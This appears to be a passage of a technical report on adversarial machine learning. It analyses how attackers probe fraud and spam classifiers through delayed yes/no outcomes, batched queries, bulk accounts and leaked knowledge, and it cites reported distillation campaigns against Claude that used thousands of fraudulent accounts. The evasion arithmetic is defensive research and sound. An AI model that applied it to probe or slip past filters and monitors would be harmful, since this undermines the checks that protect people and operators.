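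How quickly attackers recover also shows whether they find a way through at random or after a fixed delay. If they find one at random, at a rate of 0.1 a day, they beat about 26% of classifiers by day 3 and 45% by day 6. If they always need exactly ten days, they beat none by then. A defender that replaces every classifier after six days can still tell these cases apart, but to learn how many days a slow attacker needs, it would occasionally have to leave one in place for longer.

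To test for misleading data, the defender can train two classifiers on the same day, one on all its labelled data and one without the last 70 days. Once the labels for the following month arrive, it can compare how many attacks each would have stopped at the same false alarm rate. If attackers are changing their methods but not planting decoys, the classifier trained with recent data should stop more. If it stops fewer, the reason may be decoys or missing labels, since many recent frauds may still be counted as honest payments. Investigating a random sample of recent payments would help to distinguish the two explanations.

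All these comparisons need labels, so they are delayed until the labels arrive. A defender can get an earlier warning by measuring changes in behaviour without labels. Tian and Rizoiu fitted a model to the posting habits of each group of accounts and measured the distance between the models. Across 18 pairs of groups, detectors tended to do worse on groups further from their training data, with a rank correlation of −0.58.

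But a small change in behaviour doesn't show that the classifier still works. Of the groups compared with Russia's Internet Research Agency, Russian military intelligence ran the accounts that behaved most like the agency's by this measure, yet the detector trained only on past campaigns missed 58% of them at a false-alarm rate of 10%. A large change is still a good reason to label a sample at once.

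## When the attacker knows more than a black box would show

The retraining schedules above represent the attacker's search by a single number, the rate λ at which it finds something that works. This suits a strictly black-box attacker, which can send any input it likes but learns only whether the classifier let that input through, perhaps after a delay. Such an attacker starts with no other information, such as a list of features, an old version of the classifier or another attacker's results.

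Many real attackers know more than a black box would show, but some can't choose their inputs freely. A fraudster, for instance, can decide how much to charge to a stolen card but not how long the cardholder has had the account.

The games in earlier sections disagree about what the attacker knows.

| What the attacker knows | Where the report has met it |
| --- | --- |
| The current classifier and the rule for updating it | Haghtalab and colleagues; Albert and colleagues |
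| The current classifier | Hardt and colleagues; Brückner and Scheffer |
| A set of classifiers that includes the current one | Cohen and colleagues |
| Earlier classifiers only | Shao and colleagues |
| A prompt yes or no for any input it sends | The spammer with a test account |
| One late yes or no per attempt | The fraudster who waits for the shop to send the phone |

An attacker that can read the current classifier can work out outcomes in advance instead of waiting for them. Lengthening the outcome delay then has no effect, except that it may also delay the attacker's gains. The delay slows learning only for attackers towards the bottom of the table.

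A defender that doesn't know which row applies can plan for the best-informed attacker. In the threshold example, θ = 0.5 never loses more than 0.75, whatever the attacker knows. The cheaper policies all rely on the attacker not knowing something. (Whether secrecy also helps a defender that is still learning is a separate question, discussed with the attackers who know only earlier classifiers.)

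### What outcomes give away

Lowd and Meek studied how much an attacker can learn from yes-or-no answers alone. Their attacker has an ideal message, the one with the best sales pitch, and any change makes it less effective. The attacker also has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The goal is to find a message that passes and is nearly as good as the ideal one, which is much easier than reconstructing the whole classifier.

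Their main results are for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and compare the total with a threshold. If the features are numbers, the attacker can estimate the relative weights as precisely as it likes, and each further digit of precision takes only a few more queries per feature. If the features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word is present, even finding out whether a given feature ever affects the verdict is NP-hard. Yet when all changes count equally, the attacker can efficiently find a message that evades the classifier with at most twice the minimum number of changes, so a classifier can give little protection even when the attacker knows little about it.

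Some classifiers resist this. If a filter passes only two of all possible messages and the attacker knows the worse one, the attacker may have to try nearly every message to find the other, though such a filter would be useless for email.

Lowd and Meek tested the idea on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, both standard linear methods. The filters used almost 290,000 features, while the simulated attackers knew only a list of English words. They ran each setting 1,000 times.

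| Words the attacker could use | Filter | Median number of words changed | Median number of queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common ones | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 common ones | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random ones | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
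| 1,000 random ones | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

More than half of the messages the attacker found were within 17% of the lowest possible cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a starting point, which were 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% of runs against maximum entropy.

The shorter lists cut the number of queries by a factor of ten or more and added at most 11 words to the median message. So an attacker with a rough idea of which words matter can avoid most of the queries. These attackers weren't strictly black-box, since every word on their lists was a feature of the filter. The filters also never changed, and they answered queries immediately.

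### A filter that declines to answer

Many systems can decline to decide instead of answering yes or no, as when a bank sends a payment for manual review or a platform asks for another document. In the preprint *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries*, Gaikwad (2026) asks which inputs a filter should decline to decide when it can do so for only a limited share. The answer depends on whether the attacker already knows the classifier.

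In the paper's example, a fraud filter gives each transaction a risk score x between 0 and 1, accepts it if x is below a threshold b, and may decline 30% of transactions. Under a coin rule, it declines each transaction with probability 0.3, whatever the score. Under a boundary rule, it declines the transactions with scores closest to b. If scores are evenly spread and b = 0.5, it declines those with scores between 0.35 and 0.65.

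An attacker that knows b tries to get a transaction accepted with a score just below it. This works seven times in ten under the coin rule, so the attacker needs 1.4 tries on average, but it never works under the boundary rule. The coin rule protects better against an attacker that doesn't know b, because a declined transaction reveals nothing about b, whereas under the boundary rule it shows that b is within 0.15 of the score just tried.

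Gaikwad generalises this to classifiers with many features. The result depends on the VC dimension d, a measure of the complexity of a family of classifiers, and on ε, the share of ordinary inputs on which the attacker's reconstruction may be wrong. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. In the worst case, the attacker needs on the order of d/ε queries under the coin rule and d log(1/ε) under the boundary rule. Ignoring constants, with d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the attacker needs about 1,000 queries under the coin rule and 66 under the boundary rule. With ε = 0.001, these rise to about 10,000 and 100.

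Mixing the two rules doesn't combine their strengths. If the filter uses the coin rule for a random half of inputs, the informed attacker needs only 2.9 tries on average. The searching attacker still learns at the fast rate, though it needs about twice as many queries. At ε = 0.01, the filter would have to use the coin rule about 99% of the time to get that rule's full protection against a search, and the informed attacker would then need only 1.4 tries again.

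The gap between the rates disappears in several cases that Gaikwad identifies. With one feature, an attacker that chooses its own inputs can halve the range with every yes or no. The coin rule wastes only three tests in ten, so the attacker does nearly as well under either rule. The rates also match for linear classifiers if the data are well behaved, for example normally distributed. Finally, the fast rate requires a band around the boundary that is not much wider than ε. With the 30% band above, a declined transaction locates b only to within 0.15, which is little help to an attacker that wants it to within 0.01. But an attacker that only wants to get through can ignore b and look for the edge of the band, where acceptances turn into reviews.

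The gap may be narrower than the paper claims. Its proof of the fast rate assumes that the verdict changes only once along certain known directions, and it finds each change by binary search. An ordinary yes or no halves the range as well as a refusal does, so an attacker that can send any input could apparently run the same search under the coin rule, repeating any test that got no answer. The proof of the slow rate assumes that the attacker rarely comes across the inputs that matter, which is reasonable only if the attacker can't choose its inputs. The result is therefore most convincing for attackers with little control over what they send.

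The experiments are consistent with this reading. They cover seven classification tasks, with one predicting income from census data, two each distinguishing a pair of image types, and four sorting text. The defender used logistic regression, and the attacker trained a copy on the defender's answers to randomly chosen inputs. The attacker received either the verdict alone or the verdict and a counterfactual, meaning the nearest input with the opposite verdict. Without counterfactuals, the attacker needed about 5 to 200 times as many queries to get the copy's disagreement with the original down to 2%. The gap was largest for film reviews and toxic comments, and smallest for news topics and handwritten digits.

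On the income task, Gaikwad also tested an attacker that received only verdicts but chose its queries. Choosing them closed much of the gap between random queries and counterfactuals. After 1,000 queries, the attacker's copy disagreed with the original on 0.6% of inputs, compared with 2.4% for random queries and 0.1% for counterfactuals.

A counterfactual explanation contains much more information than a refusal, because it gives the attacker an exact point on the decision boundary. The experiments are therefore good evidence that explanations leak information about the classifier, but they don't measure how much an attacker can learn from a filter's refusals. The results matter to a bank that tells rejected applicants what would have got them the loan.

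A further test on two of the tasks gave an informed attacker up to 50 tries. The attacker succeeded in all 200 trials when the filter declined nothing and when it declined 30% of inputs at random, and in none when the filter declined everything near the boundary. But in this test "near" extended to the 90th percentile of distances from the boundary, so the filter declined about 90% of the available inputs, far more than the 30% it declined at random.

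An informed attacker that can't get through near the boundary will settle for a weaker attack. Suppose the defender in the threshold example keeps θ = 0.5 but sends everything between 0.35 and 0.65 to reviewers, who stop every attack they see. The attacker then plays just below 0.35. If the share of legitimate inputs at or above any point x is (1 − x)², the filter flags 12% of them and sends 30% for review. The defender's loss is 0.47 if a review harms nobody, but 0.77 if it harms the sender as much as a flag does. The loss is lower than the fixed threshold's 0.75 only if each review does less than about nine-tenths as much harm as a flag.

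### Delay limits rounds, not queries

The attackers in the Hotmail experiment received each answer immediately. If each answer took 7 days, an attacker who waited for it before sending the next query would need more than 170 years to make 9,000 queries. An attacker can shorten this by sending many queries at once.

*Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) studies learners that must request each label. It distinguishes query complexity, the number of labels a learner requests, from round complexity, the number of batches in which it requests them. An outcome delay makes each round longer but doesn't limit the number of queries per round.

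Suppose an attacker wants to locate a threshold to 1 part in 1,024. With one test per round, it can halve the range each time, so it needs ten rounds (2¹⁰ = 1,024). With 31 evenly spaced tests per round, it can divide the range into 32 parts each time, so it needs only two (32² = 1,024).

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Time if outcomes take 7 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 70 days |
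| 3 | 5 | 15 | 35 days |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 14 days |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 7 days |

The same trade-off occurs in computing. *On Parallel Searching* (Snir, 1985) analyses how fast several processors can search a sorted table together. If they can read the same entry at the same time, p processors need roughly (log n)/(log p) steps to search a table of n entries.

A defender that retrains every 30 days would be fairly safe from the attacker with one test per round, because that attacker would have finished only four rounds. The attacker with 31 tests per round would have finished after 14 days and could exploit the result for another 16. Against θ = 0.5, it can already earn almost 0.5 after a week, because the best of its first 31 tests to get through is at about 0.47. The attacker with one test per round needs five weeks to get that close.

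Extra tests are worthwhile if they cost less than the attacker would earn in the days they save. Assume the attacker earns nothing until it finishes its search. Going from one test per round to 31 saves 56 days for 52 extra tests, which is worthwhile if a test costs less than roughly one day's earnings. Going from 31 to 1,023 saves only 7 days for 961 extra tests, so a test would have to cost less than 1/137 of a day's earnings. If each test requires a new account, the defender can influence this choice through the price of an account. If accounts are free, delay achieves little, because the attacker needs only one round.

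Parallel tests also work for more complicated classifiers. *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (2026) studies classifiers made of boxes, each of which sets an upper and a lower limit on every feature. Suppose there are two boxes and five features, and the attacker wants to know the verdict on each of 10,240 inputs. Ignoring constant factors, a lemma in the paper implies that about 320 random tests reveal the verdicts on all but about 320 inputs, which the attacker can test in a second round. The paper's method that uses the fewest tests needs about 100 but takes nine rounds. If each outcome takes 7 days to arrive, the attacker can choose between about 640 tests in two weeks and about 100 tests in nine weeks.

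Parallel tests help much less if each answer determines where to look next. *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4* (Huseynzade, 2025) calculates exactly how many reads it takes to follow a chain of tables in which each entry points to a place in the next table. With ten tables of 1,024 entries, a reader needs ten reads if it has ten rounds, but 8,194 if it has only two, because it then has to read eight of the tables in full. Unlike a single threshold, a defence made of successive checks might partly resemble this chain if an attacker could examine each check only after passing the one before.

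### Accounts in bulk

How many tests an attacker can run at once depends largely on how many identities it can obtain. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its language model, Claude. It said they used the answers to train their own models, a method known as distillation. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

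This is the company's own statement about its competitors, and outsiders can't check the attribution. The campaigns also aimed to copy a model's abilities, not to get harmful inputs past a classifier, so they are evidence only of how many accounts and queries a determined organisation can manage, which is what matters here. Anthropic says that a single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that were banned. With one test per account, a network of that size could locate a threshold to 1 part in 20,000 in a single round, so a 7-day feedback delay would hold it up for only 7 days.

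Limiting the number of accounts isn't enough if each account can send unlimited queries. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. At the peak, just over 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or more than 800 each. With a limit of 100 a day per account, the same traffic would have required about 30,000 accounts.

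Anthropic has tightened its checks on the account types that the networks exploited most, including those for education and security research. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that stopping mass account creation completely is very hard but that slowing it is worth the effort. Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* reports his remarks and adds that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax didn't respond to CNBC's request for comment. The calculation above supports Klein's view, since a moderate price per account can keep an attacker from buying the extra accounts needed to save the last few weeks. But stricter checks also burden honest users, especially those who lack the right documents.

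Detection can slow an attacker without catching it. The Straits Times reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed on live conversations with their own customers instead of sending queries in bulk. Traffic like this is hard to tell from ordinary use, but an attacker that hides in it gives up much of its choice of inputs. Gaikwad's slow rate applies best to such an attacker.

### Knowledge from other sources

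An attacker may also learn about a classifier without sending it anything. Each source of such knowledge changes a different part of the model.

| Source | What it changes |
| --- | --- |
| A similar model that the attacker can study | Outcome delay, which no longer applies to most of the search |
| Published documentation | The range in which the search starts, and so the number of rounds |
| An insider | Classifier lag, which falls to zero |
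| Findings shared among attackers | The number of tests per round, and so the discovery rate λ |
| Knowledge that survives retraining | The probability q that a new classifier closes a way through |

An attacker with a similar model can get immediate answers from it and use the real classifier only to confirm them. If the similar model narrows the search to 1/32 of the scale, one round of 31 tests finishes it in 7 days, and an attacker with one test per round needs 35 days instead of 70. The benefit depends on how similar the model is. In Gaikwad's text experiments, the attacker had the same encoder (the component that turns text into numbers) as the defender. The paper does not establish whether the results would hold with a different encoder. A defender that builds its classifier on a widely available encoder should probably assume that attackers have it too.

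Documentation usually narrows the attacker's search but doesn't complete it. Shao and colleagues mention that universities often publish the cutoff scores of past years. If all the past cutoffs lie within a quarter of the scale and the next one will too, an applicant with one test per round needs eight rounds instead of ten. A description of which features the classifier uses can save much more, as the shorter word lists did in the Hotmail experiment. Honest users need much of the same information to follow the rules, so a defender can't simply withhold it.

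An insider removes the classifier lag for as long as the access lasts, and may also reveal when the next version is due. This does the most damage to a defender that relies on hidden random draws. If an insider passes on every draw of the randomised threshold filter, the defender's expected loss rises from 0.49 to about 0.85, which is worse than if it had published θ = 0.5. Retraining limits the damage from a single leak to the rest of the current interval, unless the insider also leaked the rule for choosing the next classifier.

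Attackers who share their findings benefit from each other's tests. If ten attackers search independently and each needs 100 days on average to find a way through, sharing gives all ten a way through after 10 days on average. With the costs from the section on retraining, the defender's lowest achievable average loss is then 0.47 a day. If each attacker caused a tenth of the damage and kept its findings to itself, that loss would be 0.22 a day, and the defender could retrain every 17 days instead of every 6. Competing attackers have a reason to keep their findings secret, because a method that everyone uses is likely to appear in the defender's training data sooner.

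Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking whether the knowledge used to defeat a classifier today would still be useful tomorrow if its owner retrains it frequently. In the threshold example, the answer depends on how far the threshold moves. Suppose the attacker knows the old threshold, and each update moves it by at most 1/32 of the scale in either direction. The new threshold then lies in an interval that covers a sixteenth of the scale. An attacker with one test per round can find it in six rounds instead of ten, and an attacker with 63 tests per round needs only one. A defender that makes only small adjustments therefore loses much of the benefit of retraining. A defender that alternates between two thresholds the attacker knows loses nearly all of it, because one test reveals which is in use.

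Attackers can keep their accounts and working methods after an update, even if their knowledge of the old classifier no longer applies. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This is missing from models in which every update sends the attacker back to the start. Changing how the filter answers, as well as what it decides, might help. Gaikwad suggests resetting the rule for declining inputs at fixed intervals, but has no evidence yet on whether that would protect against informed and searching attackers at once.

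### What the defender can't see

The defender also sees the attacker only through outcomes. It sees the inputs its classifier flags and the attacks people report, but not the attacks that succeed unnoticed.

Suppose the threshold is θ = 0.5 and there are 200 attacks a day, half at 0.8 and half just below 0.5. The filter flags the attacks at 0.8, and users report 10% of the others. The defender's records then show 110 attacks, of which 9% got through, although the true share is 50%. If the attackers at 0.8 also learn to stay below the threshold, all 200 attacks succeed, but users report only 20. Recorded attacks fall by 82% while successful attacks double.

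If the filter flags few attacks, there may therefore be few attackers, or the attackers may know the classifier very well. An attacker that is still searching will have some tests flagged. In the search with 31 tests per round, for example, the filter flags 16 of the 62 tests. But if every test comes from a separate account, the defender sees 16 accounts with one flagged message each, which look much like ordinary spam.

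The defender has to look across accounts to recognise the search. Anthropic describes prompts that seem harmless individually but form a clear pattern when variations of them arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It linked accounts by shared payment methods, timing and technical details of their requests, none of which is available to a classifier that judges each request by its content. Anthropic counted only the 24,000 accounts it found, so its figures can't show how many others it missed.

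The defender can estimate how many attacks it misses by investigating a random sample of the inputs its classifier let through. If 1% of those inputs are attacks, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If 0.1% are attacks, the defender needs about 3,000. It can investigate the whole sample at once, so with enough staff a larger sample needn't take longer. Here too, label delay limits the number of rounds, not the number of queries. But a larger sample doesn't shorten the wait to see how attackers respond to a new classifier.
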